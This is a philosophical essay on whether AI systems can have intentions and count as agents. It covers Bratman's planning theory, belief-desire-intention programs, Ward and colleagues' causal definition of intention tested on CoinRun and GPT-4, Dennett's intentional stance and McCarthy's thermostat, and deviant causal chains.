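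In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make you sick but do nothing worse. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon you have nothing to gain by drinking. If you foresee this, it is hard to see how you could form the intention. Edward McClennen replied that you should adopt a policy of carrying out such plans, since people with that policy get the money. Bratman disagrees, because a person who asks for reasons will also ask for a reason to drink and won't find one.

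He suggests, however, that McClennen's policy might suit a machine. Its engineers need only ask which policy works best in the long run and then build it in. The machine might keep a commitment that a reflective person in its place would abandon.

### From a theory of planning to a program

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), define intention by the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Their main building block is the *persistent goal*. A 1994 online summary, *Cohen and Levesque*, gives two conditions for having one:

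1. The agent has the goal that something become true, and believes that it isn't true yet.
2. The agent will not drop the goal until it believes either that the goal has been achieved or that it never will be.

An agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal of doing it while believing, just beforehand, that it is about to do it. The belief requirement excludes some accidental successes. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, Bridewell describes a woman who means to give away an old coat but can't find it. She takes a box of other things to a donation centre, unaware that her mother has put the coat in the box. She intended to donate the coat and did, but she never believed that she was about to donate it.

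Programs in this tradition have separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions. The desires may conflict, but the intentions have to be compatible. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe the program as a loop:

1. Read the list of recent events and generate options.
2. Deliberate, and select some of the options.
3. Add the selected options to the intentions.
4. If an intention calls for an action now, perform it.
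5. Take in new events from outside.
6. Drop the desires and intentions that have succeeded.
7. Drop the ones that have become impossible.

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) add a filter between the first two steps to discard options that conflict with existing intentions. They illustrate the filter with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment.

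Suppose Rosie's job is to fix a faulty display. The program generates some options and selects replacing the picture tube, because tubes often burn out. It now intends to fix the display and, as a means to that, to replace the tube. Replacing the tube requires a spare, so the robot collects one and goes to the terminal. There it finds that somebody has turned the contrast all the way down.

Turning up the contrast is a new option that conflicts with the intention to fix the display by replacing the tube, so the filter would normally discard it. But the designers have specified exceptions, and the new repair is cheaper by enough to trigger one. The program therefore compares the two repairs, drops the intention to replace the tube, and turns up the contrast. The display works, so on the same pass through the loop the program also drops the intention to fix it. That intention had lasted through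 the whole job, even though the method of repair changed.

Bratman and colleagues vary what the robot finds when it arrives:

| What the robot finds | Does it reconsider? | Does that pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is down | Yes, and it changes its plan | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable, which is slightly better than replacing it | Yes, and it changes its plan | No, deliberating costs more than it gains |
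| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes, and it keeps its plan | No |
| There is another spare tube, worse than the one it brought | No | Yes |
| There is another spare tube, slightly better, and comparing them is easy | No | No |
| There is another spare tube, slightly better, but comparing them would hold up important work | No | Yes |

No set of exceptions will get every case right. If the designers make the robot reconsider more readily, it will waste more time on comparisons like those in the second and third rows. If they make it reconsider less readily, it will miss more improvements like the one in the fifth. A filter that let through exactly the options worth switching to would make deliberation unnecessary. Cariani proposes reconsidering whenever a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect that takes almost no effort to check. Here, that could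 be the price of a new tube.

Programs can also differ in what makes them drop an intention. Suppose the owner of the terminal no longer wants it repaired, and Rosie's desires change to match. An agent that Rao and Georgeff call *open-minded* drops the intention. A *single-minded* agent responds only to changes in its beliefs, so it carries on as long as it believes the repair is possible and unfinished. A *blindly committed* agent rejects even the belief that the terminal is beyond repair. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals, as defined above, make an agent single-minded.

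Rao and Georgeff's main example is an air traffic management system that was on trial at Sydney airport in 1995 with live radar data. One part of it worked out the best order for aircraft to land in, then kept to that order until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. A change in the wind alone did not make it recalculate. Classical decision theory would have required a new calculation, but the wind might have changed again before the calculation finished.

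The landing order did much of what Bratman says an intention does. It settled a question, guided what the system did next, and stayed in place despite changes that would have altered the original decision. On a functionalist view, that is good evidence that the program had a simple kind of intention. The label "intentions" is not evidence, because a programmer can attach it to any list in a computer's memory. Someone who thinks the program's states are not really about aircraft will deny that it has intentions, but she would also deny that it has beliefs.

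### Does an intention end deliberation?

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an anonymous 2026 conference abstract, challenges Bratman from the perspective of reinforcement learning. It attributes to him the claims that forming an intention comes before planning and concludes deliberation, and that it shifts people's thinking from ends to means. The abstract argues instead that planning is just simulating the outcomes of future decisions, as in model-based control, and that this simulation selects means and ends together.

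Suppose a concert is worth 10 to someone and a film is worth 7. She can reach the concert only by taxi, which takes 6 off the value of the evening, while walking to the cinema takes off 1. If she settled on the concert before considering how to get there, she would choose the worse evening, because the concert is worth 10 − 6 = 4 after travel and the film is worth 7 − 1 = 6. If she simulated both evenings in full, she would choose the film and the walk together. People often choose this way, as in Daw's two-stage game.

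The abstract is right that people don't generally choose an end before thinking about means. Still, Bratman has a good reply, starting from his remark that "we are not frictionless deliberators". The woman can't simulate the whole evening down to where she will sit and what she will do if the film has sold out. At some point she has to stop simulating and leave the house. She then needs something to keep her walking towards the cinema without repeating the comparison at every corner, and Bratman thinks intentions do this. Her intention ends deliberation about whether to see the film, but she still has to find a seat, and she can use more simulation for that.

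A technique mentioned in the abstract supports Bratman's view here. Researchers keep simulations manageable by grouping fine-grained actions into "options", so that reaching for a drink can count as one step instead of a long series of arm angles. A system that starts an option normally continues until some stopping condition holds, which is already a small commitment.

The critique would be stronger against a being that could simulate everything instantly, because reconsidering would take it no time or effort. Cariani partly agrees, accepting that a separate filter is redundant for tasks where deliberation takes little enough time and computation. But Cariani doubts that faster computers will make intentions obsolete, because deliberation is unlikely to become that easy for open-ended tasks, such as finishing a half-written script or deciding when to change the subject of a conversation.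 Stable plans also help with coordination, since it is hard to make plans with someone who cancels lunch whenever something slightly better comes up, even if they think quickly.

### The aim behind an act

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention with which an agent acts. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some alternative action would make the alternative just as good for the agent. Suppose Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she waters them intending to make them grow.

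The definition gives an exact way to separate what an agent intends from side effects that it merely foresees. Suppose a commander can order a strike that destroys a factory, which is worth +10 to him, and harms the people living nearby, which is worth −2. The strike is worth 10 − 2 = 8, and doing nothing is worth 0. We can now ask what doing nothing would be worth if various outcomes were certain to happen anyway:

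| Guaranteed if he does nothing | Value of doing nothing | At least as good as the strike (8)? |
|---|---|---|
| The factory's destruction | 10 | Yes |
| The harm to the neighbours | −2 | No |
| Both | 10 − 2 = 8 | Yes |

He intends the destruction, because he would have no reason to strike if the factory were going to be destroyed anyway. If only the harm were going to happen anyway, he would still have a reason to strike, so the harm is a side effect. The last row doesn't make the harm intended as part of a pair, because Ward and colleagues count only sets of outcomes from which nothing can be removed, and the destruction is enough without the harm.

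Suppose instead that the factory is worthless, and the commander expects the neighbours' suffering to make the enemy surrender, which is worth +10. The strike is again worth 10 − 2 = 8. But if the harm were guaranteed even if he did nothing, the enemy would still surrender, and doing nothing would also be worth 8. Under the definition, he now intends the harm as a means, although he dislikes it as much as before. He can therefore intend something without wanting it for its own sake.

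Some acts have several aims, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues' example is a woman who donates to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3, so that donating is worth 6 − 3 = 3. If she were guaranteed one of the benefits without donating, keeping the money would be worth only 2 and she would still donate. If she were guaranteed any two, keeping the money would be worth 4 and she would keep it. Each benefit belongs to a pair just large enough to change her choice, so she intends all three. The charity also signs her up for a newsletter she doesn't care about, which she doesn't intend because it belongs to no such pair.

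Calling an outcome a side effect doesn't excuse it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern, and who keeps pumping after he discovers that the water is poisoned. He doesn't intend to poison the people in the house, but according to the encyclopedia he poisons them intentionally. The law also has a category for side effects that were almost certain. The definition identifies an agent's aims, and an agent can do something intentionally without aiming at it.

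Ward and colleagues developed their definition from one that Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published in 2018. Under the earlier definition, as Ward and colleagues present it, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to influence the matter in question, the outcome is possible given what it does, and no possible outcome would be better for it. The two definitions give the same result for the factory but different results for a recommendation program whose goal is to keep a user watching. The program can show addictive videos, but its best outcome would be for the user to fall asleep with the app running, which it can't bring about. Under the earlier definition, the program intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep, whereas under the new one it intends this only when its choice of videos makes the difference.

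The new definition gives the better answer here, because it is odd to say that an agent intends something it knows it can't affect, or to deny that it intends an outcome just because something better might have happened by luck.

### Finding an aim from the outside

The calculations about the factory use the commander's own values and beliefs. Researchers seldom know these directly for an AI system, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, in which researchers guarantee that an outcome will happen whatever the system does and see whether its behaviour changes. A change is evidence that the system was acting to cause the outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with the original definition for an ideal system, one that does the best thing whenever an outcome is guaranteed in this way and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

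Ward and colleagues first apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Researchers had trained an agent by reinforcement learning on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went to the end of the level. Having the coin within reach didn't change what the agent did, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in various places did change course, so by the same test they did intend to get it. Strictly, the first result shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason by itself, since a full test would have to fix every combination of outcomes that included the coin.

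The other tests used GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, and the model told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that it had intended to get the user medical attention. They also told the model to make a user say "banana". It hinted at the fruit until the user said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead.

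One result shows how the test can mislead. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user how to make explosives. More plausibly, the added sentence revealed what the text was about. Ward and colleagues consider both this explanation and the possibility that the sentence made the model give more weight to harmlessness relative to helpfulness.

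This problem arises in any conversation, because the researcher can guarantee an outcome only by adding words, which can affect the model in other ways. Even mentioning the ambulance may also indicate how serious the situation is. Changing one thing at a time is much easier with a coin in a video game.

The behavioural test is also very easy to pass. A thermostat stops heating if the room is certain to stay warm, so under the test it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their test covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent. Attributing an intention then becomes a matter of degree. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) goes further and gives agents a numerical "intention quotient", which investigators could use after an autonomous system has caused unintended harm.

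### What the aim of one act leaves out

Ward and colleagues say that their definition does not cover intentions for the future, and they apply it to a single decision. A commander who planned the strike for months and one who thought of it a minute ago can have the same values and beliefs when they give the order, in which case they have the same intention under the definition. The definition also does not cover the months beforehand, when the first commander ruled out other operations because they would have interfered with the strike.

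Even during an act, an aim can differ from an intention. Suppose a scientist applies for two grants whose rules forbid holding both. She wouldn't apply for a grant she already had, so by the causal definition she acts with the intention of winning each. But she can't plan to hold both, because she knows that's impossible. Bratman would say that she intends only to *try* for each. Others reply that this makes "intention" needlessly ambiguous, and that intentions sometimes conflict. Whoever is right, she can't base further plans on winning either grant the way Bratman could base his on being in San Francisco on Sunday night.

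The causal definition handles the agent's own view of what it is doing better, but only in the version that uses the agent's beliefs. Ward and colleagues discuss a man, Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to cause it *by this act*, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. The C-4 case raises the same issue. GPT-4 may have been translating some French, or it may have been explaining how to make a bomb. The words it produced are the same either way, so an observer who knows only what it did can't tell which description it was acting under.

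Elizabeth Anscombe thought it was central to intention that someone who does a thing intentionally knows she is doing it and can say why. Many philosophers think this is too strong, but a behavioural test can't detect this kind of self-knowledge. A belief-desire-intention program has a modest version of it, because it stores its intentions in a form it can look up. Rosie could report that it was turning the knob to fix the display, and the report would come from the same record that was guiding its actions.

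Bridewell argues that such programs still lack much of what people expect of someone who intends something. In experiments by Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe, people treated skill as part of acting intentionally, so a beginner who aims at the bullseye and hits it once has mostly been lucky. Intentions also direct attention. A driver may miss a clearly marked exit because his intention to change the radio station has drawn his attention away from the road. A program can store the same intention without any such effect on what it notices.

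Engineers could build some of this into a program, for example by having it record how reliably it succeeds at different tasks and use its current intentions to decide which sensor readings to process first. GPT-4 had no separate store of intentions for a researcher to inspect. When Ward and colleagues told it to write out its reasoning in a harder version of the banana game, it wrote that the user had to say "monkey" first, then tried to make that happen. The behavioural test can't show whether this apparent statement of intention describes what was guiding the model.

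## Is a system an agent whenever treating it as one predicts its behaviour?

Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict a great deal of its behaviour by assuming that it does. If he is right, we can find out whether a program is an agent without looking inside it. He counted a thermostat as an extremely simple case of such a system. A thermostat also passes Ward and colleagues' test for intention, and many people would conclude from this that the test is too easy.

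### Three ways to predict

Dennett first wrote about such systems in *Intentional Systems* (1971). In *True Believers* (1981), he compares three strategies for predicting what something will do. Taking the *physical stance* means predicting from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Taking the *design stance* means assuming that the thing will work as designed. This lets you predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips, but not if the clock is full of liquid helium and may not work as designed.

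The third strategy is the *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It has three steps:

1. Work out what the system ought to believe. Roughly, these are the truths that matter to its interests and that it has been in a position to learn.
2. Work out what it ought to want, given its purpose or its needs.
3. Predict that it will do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true.

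Suppose a chess computer could take your knight but would lose a rook a few moves later. You predict that it will leave the knight alone, because it "knows" about the rook and "wants" to keep it. You can predict this without having seen its program. You often can't predict the exact move this way, but you can narrow a large number of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen likely ones.

Dennett calls something an *intentional system* if this strategy predicts its behaviour both usefully and voluminously. This requirement excludes many things, including a lectern. If we say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. But we already knew that, and we chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so we have learned nothing new about what the lectern will do.

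### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy reached a similar view by thinking about how people understand and repair programs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) calls ascribing a belief to a machine *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and *useful* when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

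McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on. McCarthy granted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, but he maintained that ascribing them was legitimate, partly to provoke people who considered such talk sloppy.

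McCarthy thought that the beliefs we ascribe to a machine should be fairly consistent, include their own obvious consequences and change sensibly as information comes in. Together with the machine's goals, they should account for what it does. They should also be as few as possible, so we ascribe none to a stone. He compared ascribing beliefs to breaking a cipher. Codebreakers can't prove that their solution is the only one, but they almost never find two different solutions unless the message is very short.

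Dennett points out that a thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. Its states are about temperature only because of what it is connected to. But suppose engineers give the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition makes it harder to find anything else the machine could be controlling, and so harder to interpret its states as being about anything but heating. Dennett thinks there is no particular point along the way at which real beliefs begin.

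Ascribing beliefs is more useful when a system is complicated or broken. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat was wrong about the water's temperature. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve. Someone whose job won't run on a shared computer can ask whether the system thinks he has used up his quota, without knowing how it stores quotas. Even a programmer with the complete code may prefer to reason about the program's beliefs, because simulating the program and its surroundings could be a billion times too slow.

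In *Can Computers Think?*, John Searle mocks McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs, calling it his favourite exaggeration about computers and saying that he admires McCarthy's courage. Searle had dismissed the idea in an earlier paper, and McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), where he denied that telephones, light switches and calculators all have beliefs. He argued that we should ascribe beliefs to a machine only if that is the best way to express what someone knows about it. For example, we can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), he compared the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero. We wouldn't need numbers if we only counted single things, but a number system works better with one and zero in it.

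The comparison is a good answer to ridicule, since general theories often have trivial cases. But it assumes that a thermostat's states and a person's beliefs belong on the same scale, as one and a million do. Searle denies this, because he thinks a person's beliefs have meaning and a program's states have none.

### In the system or in the observer?

The usefulness of the intentional stance depends on who is predicting. An engineer can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, while the user of a complicated program may have no alternative to attributing them. If an agent were just anything that an observer finds it convenient to treat as one, the same machine could be an agent for its user but not for its engineer.

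Some of Dennett's early remarks suggest this reading. Stephen Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), quotes a passage in which Dennett says that whether an object is an intentional system can be "settled pragmatically, without reference to whether the object really has beliefs". Dennett there leaves open whether any computer has thoughts or desires, but insists that some computers are intentional systems. By 1981 he had dropped this distinction and held that every intentional system is a believer in the fullest sense.

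Robert Nozick objected that Martians with good enough physics could predict human beings particle by particle. We would be like thermostats to them, and so might have no beliefs from their point of view. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the market would have responded the same way. Martians who saw only particles wouldn't notice what all these movements have in common.

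Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. They hear Mrs Gardner answer the phone, ask her husband whether he is really bringing the boss to dinner within the hour, and tell him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle of wine in it. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating, among much else, how the car will brake at an intersection to avoid a collision, so the human's success without such calculations would look like magic to him.

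On Dennett's considered view, we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it predicts behaviour is an objective fact. He admits that the patterns it picks out in behaviour are imperfect. If a man is deceiving himself, two interpretations of him may work equally well, and then there is no fact about exactly what he believes.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a unity condition, under which we should explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when doing so captures something that a description of mechanisms would miss. An animal, for example, seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett doubts that physiology would reveal anything that unites these behaviours and sets them apart from the rest of what the animal does. Saying that the animal wants food therefore captures what they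 have in common. The thermostat seems to fail the condition, since a single mechanism explains everything it does. McCarthy could answer that different thermostats work by different mechanisms and share only the three beliefs. But we can describe what they share just as well from the design stance, by saying that they all regulate temperature.

Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, revises Dennett's view in a more realist direction. List agrees that if we can't explain a system well without the intentional stance, this is evidence that it is an agent, but he denies that this is what makes it one. He compares this evidence to his driving licence, which shows that he can drive but isn't the ability itself. Physicists likewise treat the success of explanations that mention gravity as evidence that gravity exists.

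On List's view, unlike on Dennett's definition, a system that the intentional stance predicts reliably and voluminously can still turn out not to be an agent. List must therefore say what successful prediction is evidence of. He answers that an agent pursues goals on the basis of beliefs, which he defines as representations of how things are, and desires, which he defines as representations of how things are to be. Whether a system is an agent therefore depends partly on what happens inside it.

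### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They consider two kinds of explanation for a record of a system's inputs and outputs. A *device* explanation gives a rule for responding to inputs. An *agent* explanation gives a goal and assumes that the system usually does what best achieves it. If the two kinds start out equally likely, then by Bayes' rule

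P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed outputs, given the inputs, averaged over all the goals under consideration. M_d is the same probability averaged over all the rules. Either average can give some goals or rules more weight than others.

Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on the "knife edge" between agent and device. A small example shows why. Suppose a thermostat registers only "cold" or "hot" and can only turn the heat on or off. It could follow any of four rules, and each corresponds to a goal:

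| Rule | Goal that would produce the same behaviour |
|---|---|
| Always on | Make the room as hot as possible |
| Always off | Make the room as cold as possible |
| On when cold, off when hot | Keep the room near the setting |
| Off when cold, on when hot | Keep the room far from the setting |

Suppose the four rules are equally likely at first, as are the four goals, and that neither a device nor an agent makes mistakes. We then see the heat go on when the room is cold and off when it is hot. Only one rule and one goal fit, so M_d and M_g are both 1/4, and the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 1/2. Watching it for longer wouldn't help, because the remaining rule and goal predict the same behaviour.

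If the thermostat instead has ten possible readings, five on each side of the setting, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules but still only four goals. Once we have seen the expected response to all ten readings, M_d is 1/1,024 and M_g is 1/4, so the probability that the thermostat is an agent is above 99 per cent. It is hard to believe that a finer thermometer could make so much difference. The mistake was to treat all 1,024 rules as equally likely, when "on below the setting" is much simpler than most of them. Orseau and colleagues discuss giving shorter descriptions more weight, which would bring the probability back towards 50 per cent.

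Tests of the method used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The method calculates whether the triangle is better described as a device, which reacts to the square in front of it and its own last move, or as an agent, which heads for a balloon. When the triangle ran in circles, the calculation strongly favoured a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured an agent by more than 900 to 1. The calculation also favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because simple reactions would have been unlikely to get it there at all.

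On another run, the triangle seemed to head for the magenta balloon and then switch to the green one. For the same movements, the calculation overwhelmingly favoured an agent if it allowed for changes of goal, but a device if it assumed a single goal throughout. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on such assumptions, and describe it as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

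### What if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it isn't trying to stop the water. If the pipe were wider, the rock would be no different. They propose instead that agents are systems that would adapt their policy (their way of choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently.

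Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips with probability 0.75, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will choose left in order to end up on the right.

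We can do the same with a thermostat by replacing the heater with a cooler. An agent that wanted the room near the setting, and had time to learn about the change, would start turning the cooler on when the room was too hot. The thermostat still turns it on when the room is too cold, which makes the room colder, so by this criterion it is not an agent. It passed Ward and colleagues' test because it responds to the temperature, but it doesn't respond to changes in how its switch affects the temperature.

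Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once the learning has stopped, the trained policy generally isn't an agent, but the training process is. Butlin, by contrast, thinks the Atari player remains an agent after its engineers switch the learning off. Kenton and colleagues may be right about where the thermostat's purpose comes from, but their answer is less helpful for deciding whether a particular program intends what it does, because the agent may turn out to include the program's engineers.

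The criterion also depends partly on the observer. In one common design for reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward they will bring. If researchers model both components, the method finds two agents, an actor that follows the critic's predictions and a critic that tries to make them accurate. A coarser model of the same system contains one agent pursuing reward. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the researcher includes. Their position resembles Dennett's in that the observer chooses the description and experiments determine what is true under it.

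### What prediction can miss

A machine could converse by looking up every reply in a stored table, like the tic-tac-toe program but with a vastly larger table. We could predict its remarks by treating it as a person with opinions. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett says that a system predictable in this way is an intentional system "whatever its innards", so he seems committed to saying that the machine has beliefs.

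Dennett's best reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Adlam and colleagues argued much the same about tables for realistic environments. If each of twenty remarks could be any of a thousand, the table would need 10⁶⁰ entries to cover every conversation, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Dennett observes that designers often find that adding even slightly to what a system can do multiplies its internal complexity. A brain is finite and fast, so it must have some efficient way of generating its behaviour. He thought this was a good but inconclusive reason to look for something like a language inside it. So for any system we are likely to meet, rich and predictable behaviour is good evidence of internal organisation.

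The reply doesn't apply if somebody does build such a table. List can treat the table as a case where good evidence for agency is misleading, as a driving licence is when its holder can't drive. Dennett can't say this without adding a condition to his definition about how the system works inside.

Two different sets of desires can predict the same behaviour until circumstances change. Before researchers moved the coin from the end of the level, for example, the CoinRun agent's behaviour could be explained equally well by a desire for the coin or a desire to reach the end. Successfully predicting a system's behaviour in familiar circumstances is therefore weak evidence about which goals it has, even if it is enough to show that it has some goals.

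### Degrees and dimensions of agency

Dennett applied the intentional stance to clams, apple trees and even lightning, which an electrician told him "always wants to find the best way to ground". Counting all of these as agents seems far too generous if agency is all or nothing. Dennett replied that systems differ in degree, but so greatly that understanding a simple one tells us very little about a complex one.

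Dung develops this reply by using the stance to define only one, minimal part of agency. A system is *minimally goal-directed* if it seeks certain states in many kinds of situation and tries to maintain them when something disturbs them. "Seeks" and "tries" mean only that ascribing the goal helps us predict, understand or control the system. Dung agrees with Dennett that the patterns in a system's behaviour are objective. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid harmful substances, and chess programs qualify too. A pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state.

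Minimal goal-directedness is the first level of one of Dung's five dimensions of agency:

| Dimension | What it takes to have some | What it takes to have more |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Ascribing goals helps predict the system | Calculating the value of actions from their outcomes |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without someone's prompting | Relying more on learning than on built-in knowledge |
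| Efficacy | Affecting a virtual world, or acting under human supervision | Affecting the physical world without human help |
| Planning | Having learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching others | Making coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons, with beliefs that it can revise | Reflecting on those reasons and endorsing or rejecting them |

Dung argues that a system without minimal goal-directedness isn't an agent. A robot that chose its movements at random would move on its own and knock things over, but its activity would have no purpose. The other four dimensions of agency can vary independently. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, scores very low on efficacy but high on all the other dimensions.

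Dung calls one system more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some, so many pairs can't be ranked. A thermostat seems to do better on autonomy and efficacy than a language model without tools or memory. The thermostat runs without prompting and changes the temperature of a room, whereas the model produces text only when prompted, and a person has to act on that text. But the thermostat has learned nothing, so it scores zero on planning, where the language model may well score higher.

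Intentionality is the dimension of agency closest to the standard theory of action, and a thermostat ranks low on it. We can predict its behaviour by saying that it believes the room is cold, but it can use that "belief" only to turn on the heat.

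## Does a chain of inner causes leave out the agent?

A system's beliefs and desires can cause exactly the movement that makes sense in light of them without the system having acted. Davidson (1973), in *Freedom to Act*, describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. He didn't choose to let go, and he didn't do it intentionally, yet the movement was caused by the same belief and desire that would have explained it if he had let go on purpose.

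The standard theory of action excludes this case only by requiring that such states cause the movement "in the right way", and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is. Any theory that explains action as movement caused by inner states faces the same difficulty, whether the states are in a brain or a computer.

### Succeeding by accident

Philosophers call these cases *deviant causal chains*. In some, the deviation happens outside the body. In an example that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fired intentionally, but it is doubtful that he killed intentionally. David Armstrong proposed that an agent brings about a result intentionally only if it comes about roughly as the agent reasoned it would. The gunman reasoned that the bullet would kill the victim,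 so the killing does not meet this condition.

Armstrong's proposal doesn't help with the climber. There the chain goes wrong between the mind and the hand, and people don't reason about how their desires will move their muscles. Requiring the climber's belief and desire to make him want to loosen his grip doesn't help either, because this new want could unnerve him just as the old one did. Davidson admits in *Intending* that he had once expected to find a non-circular account of the right way. He kept the causal theory anyway, as an account of what an action consists of rather than a definition.

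The same thing can happen in a machine. Suppose a robot arm is holding a crate above a conveyor belt. Its program compares the options and stores a plan to open the gripper. Storing the plan makes a circuit draw more current, which overheats the motor that keeps the gripper shut. The motor fails, and the crate drops onto the belt as planned, but before the program has sent the gripper any command.

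A computationalist could give an answer that Davidson lacked, which is that inner states cause a movement in the right way when they do so through the steps of the program. In a computation, what happens next depends on the form of the states. The heat that made the robot drop the crate depended instead on the wiring, and a better-cooled robot running the same program would have kept hold of it.

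This works for the motor, but faults can also occur within the program. Suppose the plan is too long for the memory reserved for it, and the excess overwrites the gripper's setting with the code for "open". Every step follows the machine's rules, but the result is still an accident. To exclude this case, we must say which steps are part of the planning and which are a malfunction. The robot's designers could do this by saying what they meant the program to do, but that doesn't help with the climber, whom nobody designed.

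### Guiding a movement while it happens

Harry Frankfurt thought that agency depends on whether the person guides a movement while it is happening, and that causal theories are mistaken to focus on what set it off. Stout (2007) adopts and extends this view in *Two ways to understand causality in agency*.

A common model of motor control shows how such guidance might work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the model holds that the nervous system uses a copy of each motor command to predict the resulting movement, then compares the prediction with the intended movement and sensory feedback, and makes corrections. A robot's controller can do the same. If the gripper were opening too fast, the controller would slow it down, and if the plan changed halfway, the controller would close it again. By contrast, the overheated motor lets go regardless of the plan, and the climber's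 hand might have kept loosening even if he had changed his mind.

Feedback alone isn't enough, though. The body regulates its temperature by feedback, but sweating isn't intentional. In the robot with the memory fault, the controller might take the overwritten setting as its target and use feedback to open the gripper smoothly. The plan itself has to guide the movement, so that a different plan would have led to a different movement.

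Some odd cases meet even that condition. Stout discusses an example by Robert Audi in which Tom intends to look at his watch to cut a conversation short. Ann, who likes to think she is making people do what they would do anyway, presses buttons that make him look at it just when and how he was going to. Similarly, a remote operator could read a robot's plan and steer its arm to match, correcting every wobble. The movement would follow the plan under continuous guidance, but the guidance would come from the operator.

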